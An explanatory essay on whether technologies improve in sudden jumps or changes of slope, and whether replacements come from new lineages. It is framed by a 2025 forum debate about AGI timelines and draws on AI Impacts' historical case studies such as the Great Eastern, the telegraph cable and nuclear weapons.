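# Do heavily funded technologies improve in jumps, and are they replaced by technologies of a different lineage?

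## Two questions about how technologies change

People who study technological change mostly measure things like how fast the fastest ship crossed an ocean in a given decade, how much light a lamp gave for its power, or the price of a printed book. Such measurements help answer the first question, which is whether a technology improves gradually or in jumps when people put a great deal of money and skilled labour into it. The second question is whether a new technology that takes over a job from an old one was developed from it or came from somewhere else. Answering that requires looking inside the machines.

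The two questions are easy to confuse because in some of the best-known cases the answer to both seems to be yes. Nobody developed the atomic bomb by refining TNT, and the bomb was thousands of times more powerful for its weight. Such cases can suggest that a new kind of technology brings a jump in performance. An online argument about artificial intelligence in March 2025 separated the two questions.

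On 5 March, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI on the forum LessWrong, published a set of predictions there titled *A Bear Case*. They concerned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Ruthenis expected LLMs to become very useful tools but to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Ruthenis also expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, which might be a slight tweak to the design of LLMs or something completely new. By default, Ruthenis thought, everyone would die within a year of that discovery.

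In the comments, people discussed whether small changes to LLMs could add up to the different approach. Ruthenis thought not, for a general reason. Evolution can turn one organism into a very different one by small steps because all organisms are specified by the same kind of thing, a genome, and a chain of viable creatures connects the start to the end. Training a neural network is similar, because it repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters and each adjustment reduces the error a little. Inventors have no such common medium, so they can't get from a carriage to an aeroplane through a series of slightly altered carriages that are each worth building.

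Thomas Kwa, an engineer at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, answered that steady progress does not need a path of that kind. It needs many separate sources of improvement, each of them small once people have used up the easy ones. His example was the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the least time. Competitors had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 distinct innovations, an average speed gain of about 14 per cent each. These innovations changed nearly every part of the system. Kwa agreed that there are moments like the invention of the laser or the telegraph, but said that most technologies do not have them.

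Ruthenis then conceded that the space of ideas a human mind can conceive might serve as the common medium. But if technologies advanced only through tinkering with the best existing device, cars ought to have come from work on carriages and horse-breeding, and refrigerators from work on cold cellars. The best technology for a purpose today is often the result of many small improvements, but its ancestors need not have been the best for that purpose in their own time. In 1880 the horse was the best means of personal transport on most roads, while the ancestors of the car included stationary engines that drove workshop machinery. Ruthenis expected AGI to arrive in the same way, from some line of research now out of favour, and to look "continuous-in-retrospect, surprising-in-advance".

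Kwa distinguished two claims in the discussion. The first was that well-resourced technologies generally improve discontinuously or by huge changes of slope. The second was that technologies "often get displaced by technologies with a different lineage". Kwa agreed with Ruthenis about lineage. But the prediction of catastrophe within a year rested mostly on the claim about pace, because as much progress would have to happen in that year as in all the years leading up to it, a speed-up Kwa put at about eightfold. The prediction did not require a new lineage, since a slightly tweaked LLM design would share the lineage of existing LLMs. Kwa also doubted that the historical cases discussed favoured sudden progress. Of cars, refrigerators and rockets, Kwa counted only rockets as a real break in the trend.

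Ruthenis accepted the split and replied that the original dispute had been about continuity in the space of designs, and that continuity of performance was a completely different topic. On pace, Ruthenis declined to argue from past technologies and preferred to reason directly about how an AGI would work. The exchange ended with agreement about lineage but not about pace, and with a further disagreement about whether the history of other technologies is much of a guide to AI.

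### The terms

A *performance curve* is a plot over time of the best value anyone has achieved on some measure of a technology, such as speed, cost or accuracy. One example is a plot of how many hours the longest-lasting phone on sale each January could run on one charge. The curve would not show which company made each phone or what kind of battery was inside.

A *jump* is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. The research group AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and measures it in *years of progress*, roughly how long the old rate of improvement would have taken to produce the same gain. If the best phone's battery life had grown by an hour a year for a decade, and the next model then added twenty hours, the jump would be worth about twenty years. AI Impacts counts only jumps worth at least ten years.

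A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, and its size is the new rate divided by the old. If phones went from gaining one hour a year to gaining two, and kept gaining two, the slope change would be 2, even if no single model surprised anyone. AI Impacts estimates that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years from shortly after it, a slope change of about 2.4. Over time, a slope change can matter as much as a jump. Doubling the rate for twenty years puts a technology as far ahead as a single jump equal to twenty years of progress at the old rate. Kwa relied on the distinction between jumps and slope changes in the same thread, and gave even odds that another big innovation in AI design would show up only as a slope change.

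Both terms apply to one measure at a time, so the same machine can produce a jump on one measure and no progress on another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update on the AI Impacts research, reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours in 1858, when the fastest ships took more than a week. That was a very large jump for short messages. But the cable was so slow per word that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

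*Heavy investment* means years of money and skilled labour that go into improving the specific measure in question. Carmakers have huge research budgets, but they spend very little of that money on raising the top speed of family cars, so a flat curve for that speed would show almost nothing about the effects of heavy investment.

The *lineage* of a technology is the line of designs and working principles from which its makers developed it. An LED bulb fits the same socket as a filament bulb and does the same job, but it belongs to a different lineage because it came from semiconductor electronics rather than from improvements to the filament.

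An incumbent is the technology that is now best or most used for a purpose. *Displacement* happens when a challenger replaces the incumbent in most of its uses. Digital cameras displaced film, even though some photographers still use it. Displacement requires more than beating the incumbent on one measure, because a challenger can hold a record for decades without taking over everyday use.

Finally, *takeoff* is the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers describe a takeoff by both its speed and its smoothness, and a fast takeoff can still be smooth. Kwa, for instance, has written that current evidence points to a takeoff that is "continuous and merely very fast".

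### Continuity in performance and continuity in design

In these terms, Ruthenis's distinction is between continuity of performance and continuity of design. Performance is continuous when the performance curve has no jumps or sharp changes of slope. Design is continuous when each record holder is a modification of the one before it. The graph is enough to check whether performance is continuous, but checking design requires opening up the machines and finding out where their makers got the ideas.

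The two questions can have different answers because a performance curve records only the best figure at each date, not the kind of device that achieved it. If an unrelated device takes the record by a small margin, the curve continues as before. For example, transatlantic cables were copper until about 1980, and engineers then switched to optical fibre, which carries pulses of light through glass instead of electric current through metal. AI Impacts looked at the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables (the amount of data they could carry per second) from 1956 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

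A technology can also jump ahead while keeping the same working principle. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in New York in 1931, was a suspension bridge, a type engineers already knew well. Yet its main span was so much longer than any before it that Grace counts it among only ten events, in all the trends AI Impacts examined, that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier course. Grace is unsure what caused the jump. The crossing between New York and New Jersey may have been unusually valuable, and the designer relied on a new and unconfirmed theory that a very long deck could do without the usual stiffening trusses. The theory arguably amounted to a new design, but the bridge still worked on the same principle as earlier suspension bridges.

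The remaining combinations are more familiar. For decades the best chess programs worked by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, and programmers kept refining that method. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by their results against one another, and the top rating rose between 1984 and 2018 without ever jumping by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Explosives did improve in a jump, and the new technology was of a different lineage. Over about a thousand years, their power for a given weight had risen slowly from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight, and drew their energy from splitting atomic nuclei, a process that physicists had only recently discovered.

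The table gives one case for each combination. The measurements come from AI Impacts and Grace. Sorting the cases by lineage follows the definition above and is a matter of judgement.

| | Smooth improvement | Sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Same lineage** | Chess programs, 1984–2018: better versions of one method, no jump above ten years | George Washington Bridge, 1931: a suspension bridge more than a century ahead of the trend in span |
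| **Different lineage** | Transatlantic cables, 1956–2018: optical fibre took over from copper, no jump above ten years | Nuclear weapons, 1945: fission instead of chemical reactions, a jump of about 7,000 years |

All four combinations have occurred, but the table doesn't show how common each one is. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so sudden cases are over-represented in its collection. By the definition above, nuclear weapons did not displace chemical explosives. They released far more energy for their weight, but miners and armies still use chemical explosives for almost everything, and it is unclear whether nuclear weapons were any cheaper for the same effect.

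People who forecast AI care whether technologies improve in jumps because, as AI Impacts argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, one party could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else only if there were a large jump on the way to AGI. They care whether replacements come from a different lineage because many sceptics hold that AGI will need something other than LLMs and must therefore be far off. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a successor would most likely start from wherever LLMs stop working and continue at the same rate.

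## How to measure a jump and a change of slope

Judging whether progress continued at the same rate requires choosing a measure and a way to calculate the rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the fullest rules for doing this and describes how its researchers handled their case studies as of December 2019. The arithmetic is simple, but choices made before the calculation can change the answer a great deal.

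### Years of progress, step by step

The researchers begin with a suspected jump, such as Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for pulling the seeds out of cotton, and choose something to measure. For the gin, this could be the pounds of cotton each worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of workers injured. The choice depends a lot on which data survive. They then list the best known value at each date. Where the sources give a range, they use the lower end, so a record between 10 and 12 is listed as 10.

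For each new record they work out how fast the measure had been improving. They assume a linear trend (the same amount every year) or an exponential one (the same percentage every year) unless the data very clearly follow some other shape, and in ambiguous cases they lean towards exponential. The rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch they treat as the current trend. They don't fit a line through all the points. Then they ask how long the old rate would have taken to produce the new gain, and subtract the time that really passed:

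jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ old rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once counts as no jump. The progress only returns the measure to its old trend, although people who lived through the change might call it abrupt.

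The jump is smaller if the trend was exponential. Two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of one per cent. At that rate, getting from 600 to 800 takes about 86 years, so the jump is about 81 years. It can be smaller still if the growth rate is calculated from a longer period. If the measure had climbed from 400 to 600 over the previous century, a straight line would still rise by 2 units a year and the jump would still be 95 years. An exponential curve through the same two points grows by about 0.41 per cent a year, which makes the jump 66 years.

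Assuming an exponential trend can also increase the measured size of a jump. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's independent check of some of these cases, examines the record time for travelling round the world. An aeroplane flight in 1931 cut the record by 13 days, which was equal to 11 years of progress on a linear trend and 40.5 years on an exponential one. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was equal to 1 year of progress on the linear trend and 27.5 years on the exponential one. Whether Gagarin's flight counts as a jump therefore depends on the choice of trend, although the linear trend is a poor guide here because it takes the same amount off the record every year and eventually predicts a negative travel time.

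### The Great Eastern

The SS *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. For lack of a long record of the world's largest ships, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest fighting ships of the Royal Navy. This is a reasonable substitute, because the world record can never be lower than the navy's, and in 1855 it was only about 4 per cent higher. The world record therefore can't have been climbing much faster than the navy's.

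The navy's largest ship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, by an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from length and width. That is growth of about 0.43 per cent a year. Three years later, the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, six times the 1855 figure. At 0.43 per cent a year, that increase would have taken 419 years, so the jump is 416 years. Measured by displacement, the ship's weight, the jump is 407 years. If we instead assume that tonnage grows by a fixed number of tons each year, based on the same two navy ships, the jump in tonnage is nearly 1,800 years.

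But a third kind of curve, a hyperbola, fits the navy's ships better than either of these. Its percentage growth keeps rising, and it reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the record tonnage fell in a nearly straight line over the two centuries, and that the line reached zero in about 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was a jump of only 11 years in tonnage and 13 in displacement. These numbers could hardly have been larger, because the curve reaches infinity about 11 years after the launch. Even a ship ten times the size would have been a jump of 11 years in tonnage.

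The hyperbola describes the past well. The navy's own ships made eleven jumps in tonnage, each worth 10 to 100 years of progress, when measured against linear and exponential trends, but none when measured against the hyperbola. It failed as a forecast, because it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. AI Impacts could not explain why ship size should have followed such a curve.

Sempere avoided extrapolation by counting the years until other ships caught up. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, so by this count it was 41 years ahead. Its gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, remained the record until 1901. The 41-year figure is much smaller than 416 mainly because ships grew far faster after the 1850s than before. It is probably the best estimate of how early the ship was, but nobody could have calculated it before 1899. Someone deciding in 1858 whether the trend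 had broken would have had only the earlier ships and three defensible curves, which put the *Great Eastern* 11, 416 and nearly 1,800 years ahead.

### Slope ratios and the printing press

The *slope ratio* is the new rate of improvement divided by the old. For an exponential trend, the rate is the number of doublings per year, so the ratio equals the old doubling time divided by the new one. For example, METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, that length doubled every 7 months on the original estimate and about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, so the slope ratio is about 2. Dividing the yearly growth factors, about 10 and 3.3, would wrongly give a ratio of about 3.

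Telling a slope change from a jump requires closely spaced data points, which older technologies often lack. The printing press is the standard example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) used estimates from Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009). Each data point is the number of books that Western Europe produced in the preceding hundred years, and the points are a century apart up to 1500 and fifty years apart after that. The slope change of about 2.4 that followed the press comes from these estimates.

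Suppose only the slope changed. Output doubles every 104 years until some data point and every 43 years after it, without a leap in any single year. By the next data point, a century later, output has doubled 2.3 times, which would have taken 242 years at the old rate. Subtracting the century that passed gives a jump of 142 years, even though there was none. With yearly data, the same history would give a first false jump of 1.4 years. The false jump is always the slope ratio minus one, multiplied by the gap between data points. With a ratio of 2.4, any gap longer than about seven years produces a false jump of more than ten years.

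AI Impacts measured a jump of 180 years at 1500 and another of 138 years at 1550. The second arises because the researchers generally keep comparing new points with the old trend until the third point of fast progress, so one change of slope can produce two jumps. The 180-year jump is larger than a change of slope alone would give, and Gutenberg's press arrived only around 1450, so annual output may well have leapt in the decades after it. But the same data contain jumps of 161 years at 900 and 134 years at 1200, before Europe had printing presses. Grace concluded that the clearer effect of the press was the new, faster growth.

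The slope ratio of 2.4 is also uncertain. The manuscript estimates depend on a long series of corrections for lost and unevenly surviving books, and the estimates for printed books multiply counts of titles by rough guesses at print runs. Buringh and van Zanden's main figure, average growth of about one per cent a year over thirteen centuries, or doubling about every 70 years, does not show the change of slope.

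Recent technologies have plenty of data before a possible bend and hardly any after it. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic combined hundreds of AI tests into one score for each model. It then fitted one straight line to its record scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, and the highest figure came from a later line fitted to only two models, released two months apart. Measured instead as a jump, the same release was about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead.

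Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argued that one data point should barely change the best guess about a trend. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for this model, which would bring later gains forward without speeding up progress after that. It would take more models to tell whether there had been a one-time jump or a lasting speed-up. For example, the first suggestion that the METR trend had sped up rested on six data points, and later releases confirmed it.

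### What the measure leaves out

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of curve. AI Impacts divides measures into three kinds. A *feature* is a desirable property that isn't the main point of the technology, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* comes close to measuring how well the technology serves its purpose, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day for a cotton gin. A *value proxy* is meant to cover everything, including cost, such as the inflation-adjusted price of books.

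The *Great Eastern* was a jump in a feature, but it did not earn its owners the profit they wanted. On its first American voyage the ship took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, and interest payments were $5,000 a day. It never filled its cargo holds. AI Impacts did not calculate a value measure for ships, but the *Great Eastern* is very unlikely to have been centuries ahead on one. Jumps are also more common in features than in the other kinds of measure.

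The best-documented measure for the printing press, book production per person, has little to do with printing. Before the press, the number of universities, the number of monasteries and the growth of towns together explained almost 60 per cent of the variation in this measure. The "old rate" was therefore largely the rate at which Europe founded institutions that created demand for books. AI Impacts would have preferred a measure such as pages produced per worker per hour, but had no figures for the centuries before Gutenberg.

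Book prices are closer to what readers cared about, and they fell sharply in England after the press. They had also fallen sharply around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment. Printing looks like a jump if the trend starts after that earlier fall, but it may be the next step in a long decline if the trend starts before it. We can't tell which is right from the data, because there are only 32 price quotes for the whole period before 1450.

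Whitney's gin has a similar problem. It was a jump of 10 to 25 years when measured by pounds cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that it was a large jump when measured by cost. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years in pounds cleaned, but this more likely reflects how little anyone knows about early gins.

### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

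AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at the old rate, and moderate if it passes the ten-year threshold but falls short of 100. Because jumps are measured in years, a large one needn't involve a large improvement. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, was about 6 per cent taller than the previous record, set by Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The record had risen so slowly over the preceding millennia that the monument counts as a jump of more than a century, even after subtracting the 573 years in between.

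For this reason the researchers also judge whether the old trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. If it was, they call the jump *robust*. A jump's size doesn't determine whether it is robust. Argon flashes, an intense light source of 1943, were about a thousand years ahead of the trend in brightness, but there were only four earlier data points, and Grace did not count the jump as robust. The printing press's jump of 180 years is not robust either. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, was only 19 years ahead when it took the airspeed record in 1956, but its jump is robust because it followed some sixty earlier records that rose fairly steadily. It also marked a change of slope, with the record rising by 16 mph a year before it and 129 mph a year after.

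The label depends on one person's reading of each graph. Grace has said that more work might change the list of large robust jumps by one or two events, but that she would be surprised if it changed by more than three.

Fast-moving technologies pose the opposite problem from the Washington Monument. On METR's original trend, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 7 months, so ten years of progress is 17 doublings. To count as even a moderate jump, a single model would have to complete tasks more than 100,000 times as long as its predecessor could. A model that completed tasks a hundred times as long would be less than four years ahead, and progress would still count as continuous under these rules.

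## How many jumps a search of history found

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers at AI Impacts applied these rules to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including bridges, explosives, particle accelerators and treatments for syphilis. They wanted to know how easy it is to find a large jump and in what circumstances jumps tend to happen. They collected about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a cash bounty. They also searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt and noted their subjects.

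| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust, any size | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Robust, and a hundred years or more | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Averaging each trend's own rate gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump per year, or roughly one in ten per century. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02 per cent a year, largely because some series reach back thousands of years into periods with very poor data. Although rare, these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend, and 38 per cent in trends that had at least one.

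These numbers are at best loose upper bounds on how often technologies in general jump, because the researchers favoured cases and measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts describes its collection as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. However, the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

The 12 trends with a large robust jump also overlap, so they provide fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence. Three are versions of the height of the tallest structure, two are measures of ship size, and three are speeds for crossing the Atlantic. Of the 88 jumps, 73 come from the 16 trends in features of products, while the six performance proxies for products had two jumps in total.

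### The ten events

Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps, because a single event can set records in several trends:

- The Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC: 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was 13, about 8,500 years ahead.
- The SS *Great Eastern*, 1858: about 400 years ahead in size.
- The first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858: 2,085 years ahead in the speed of a short message.
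- The second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866: 1,335 years ahead on the same measure.
- The Paris Gun, 1918: a German gun whose shells rose 42 kilometres, 227 years ahead in altitude.
- The first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919: 351 years ahead in the speed of crossing.
- The George Washington Bridge, 1931: more than a century ahead in span.
- The first nuclear weapons, 1945: about 7,000 years ahead in power for their weight.
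- The first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957: about 500 years ahead in the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic.
- The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987: 140 years ahead in operating temperature.

The calculation for the George Washington Bridge is typical. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the record span for suspension bridges rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. The bridge then beat the record by more than 500 metres.

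Some of the events are weak evidence of what engineers could have done earlier. The Paris Gun had a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city, and the German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude came more from a change in what an army wanted than from a sudden advance in gunnery.

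### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest steamships took about nine days. In August that year a telegraph cable on the seabed began to carry messages, but it failed within about six weeks. To compare cables with ships, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a message's average speed over the crossing, using a somewhat arbitrary message length of 140 characters.

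On this measure, the fastest ships had improved from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 14 in 1856, or 0.21 knots a year. The cable reached about 455 knots. At the old rate, that gain of 441 knots would have taken 2,085 years, which is the size of the jump. An exponential trend through the same two ship speeds gives a smaller but still large jump of about 200 years.

The second cable, which carried the same message at about 35,000 knots in 1866, is a less certain case. The first cable was part of the trend by then, so the past rate of progress was much steeper. The jump equals 1,335 years of progress if speed rises by a fixed number of knots each year, but only about 12 years on an exponential trend. The second cable belongs among the ten events only if the trend was linear, much as the *Great Eastern* belongs there only if ship size was not following a hyperbola.

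The first cable's speed varied a lot. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours, while President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took only 10. At the speed of the Queen's message, a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the threshold would have been about 3,200 words.

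The measure also favours a jump because it covers only transatlantic communication. Telegraphs and semaphores (chains of towers that passed signals by sight) already worked on land, but they couldn't cross an ocean, so their progress didn't show up in the trend. AI Impacts expected this narrowness to make a jump more likely. A broader measure multiplies the data a system can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in that measure from 1840 to 2015. A later note on the page warns of uncorrected errors but says they probably don't affect this conclusion.

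Money and persistence affected when the second jump came. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the cables, couldn't raise the money for another attempt until 1864, because the public had lost confidence in the scheme. The 1865 cable snapped after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have changed the date of fast transatlantic communication by years, though it would have made little difference to the size of either jump.

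### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911. It superconducts below about 4 kelvin, or four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, the highest temperature at which a known material superconducted rose gradually, by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. The standard theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

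In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. Earlier researchers had concentrated on metal alloys. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures this as a jump of 26 years, but Grace did not count it as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The discovery was more surprising for theoretical reasons than for the temperature. In 1987, a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the jump is 140 years. Another ceramic reached 105 kelvin soon afterwards, a further jump of 10 years.

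AI Impacts also found a slope change, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, about a 14-fold increase. The later rate is an average over a very uneven period. The record passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the first ceramic superconductor. At ordinary pressures, it then stayed at about 133 kelvin for more than thirty years, according to Cold Facts' *Superconducting Temperature Record Set at Ordinary Pressures*. AI Impacts' series continues to 2015 because it includes hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts only under enormous pressure.

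### Jumps and changes of rate

Superconductors fit a wider pattern. Of the 15 trends Grace counted in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, 14 had a sharp change that coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that further fast progress is much more likely. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it.

The intensity of the brightest artificial light sources, for example, had been growing by about half a per cent a year before the argon flash of 1943, and then grew by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. A large change in slope need not come with a jump. The land speed record went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the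 whole history.

Part of the pattern comes from widely spaced data, which can make a change in the rate of progress look like a jump, as with book production. Fast progress also does not always follow a jump. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length for four decades, and the next altitude record after the Paris Gun in AI Impacts' data is a German V-2 rocket of 1942. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built within about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

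### Famous inventions that were not jumps

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of ten or more years of progress in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, although penicillin is reputed to have transformed treatment of the disease almost overnight. The largest departure from the trend was worth five years of progress and came around 1940, but even in June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938, but the researchers found the timing strange and thought they might be misunderstanding something. Cases also fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, without a jump.

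Penicillin may not have cured a larger share of the syphilis patients who completed treatment. According to a 1962 medical review, the earlier drugs, compounds of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 per cent of those who finished the course, while penicillin cured 85 per cent in its first years. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days. The big improvement was therefore in what patients had to endure, and nobody has good data on how that changed over time. AI Impacts doubts that penicillin was a large jump even in this respect, because the arsenic drugs had already been a huge improvement in 1910 over mercury, which killed many patients.

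Other famous inventions also produced no clear jump. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, probably didn't raise the record rate of fire, because other guns already fired about as fast. Radio probably didn't produce a jump in the speed of messages. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that drew wide attention to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser, seems to have been one of several comparable improvements in energy efficiency. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* suggests that it was the one that made the method affordable.

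### Sempere's list of fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to estimate what share of all technologies jump, which the AI Impacts search could not show. Sempere used 50 entries from a Wikipedia list of histories of technologies, including aviation, aluminium, furniture, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. The list's editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, so Sempere treated the entries as a roughly random sample.

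For each entry Sempere read mostly the Wikipedia article, then judged whether the technology had ever made a jump and whether the jump was big, medium or small. Sempere answered yes for 19 technologies, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. The jump was rated big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24 per cent), including the transistor, which was only a maybe. Sempere used no fixed threshold in years, and wrote in the comments on the underlying database, *Added techprior database* (2020), that some of the fields were "pretty unknown to me".

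To compare this with the AI Impacts results, Sempere assumed that about a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8 per cent, which Sempere rounded up to about 10. Leaving out printing, Sempere then measured the time to each technology's first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for technologies that jump at all. Multiplying 10 per cent by 1 per cent gives 0.1 per cent a year for any technology, the same as AI Impacts' rate. This match is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because Sempere based the one-third assumption on AI Impacts' figure of 32 per cent.

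An AI Impacts researcher compared the two studies. Of the eight technologies covered by both, Sempere had coded seven as plausibly having a big jump, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. More than half of the apparent big jumps did not turn up in the data, although Sempere thought that requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor records.

The researcher also pointed out that a broad field such as robotics has many more chances to contain a jump somewhere than a narrow one such as condoms, so the rate for a specific technology might be much lower. Sempere split the list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group.

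Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. But Shah went through the twelve big jumps and doubted that most of them resembled a sudden advance in something many people were already working hard to improve.

- Aviation and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, went from nothing to something. Few people had been working on either problem.
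- Nuclear weapons and spaceflight also went from nothing to something, but through new physical principles and enormous effort.
- Sempere's case for petroleum was that its use took off around 1850. Shah replied that use of a technology will shoot up whenever it replaces a worse one, and that the relevant question is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances jumped.
- For cars, the jump was in Henry Ford's speed of production. Cars had only just become commercially viable, so there had been little time to work on making them quickly.
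- Radar improved very fast during the Second World War because governments put so much into it, and radio improved through frequent innovations. Shah thought both were compatible with smooth progress.
- The MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Its advantages took decades to develop.

Shah accepted printing, though partly because few people had been trying to improve the copying of books, and thought rockets and aluminium were probably relevant too. If we also keep nuclear weapons and spaceflight, five of the 50 technologies remain, or 10 per cent, which is close to Sempere's lower estimate. But Shah's coding isn't more authoritative than Sempere's, because Shah admitted to knowing very little about most of these technologies and not having read most of the Wikipedia articles.

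### Sudden rises in spending

Another difficulty, which radar illustrates, is that some jumps may follow from a sudden rise in spending. The V-2, one of the advances behind Sempere's big jump in rockets, came from a programme that cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one participant recalled that several of the jumps AI Impacts found had come from jumps in investment.

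Another participant argued for keeping these cases separate from jumps that come from the technology itself. If performance rises predictably with spending, anyone who knows the budget could predict that a jump in spending will produce a jump in performance. A forecaster could estimate the chance of such a jump by asking whether anyone is able and willing to increase spending that much.

These cases show what can happen when effort rises suddenly, but not what happens when effort has been high for years. The AI Impacts data had not settled that either. Grace's questions for later work included whether jumps are rarer in trends that people put more effort into improving directly.

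## What datasets of many technologies show

AI Impacts searched for jumps. Other researchers have instead collected every long series of measurements they could find for products such as transistors, polystyrene and beer, and tested which simple formula fits them best. These collections have other biases, but the researchers didn't choose series because their graphs looked abrupt.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

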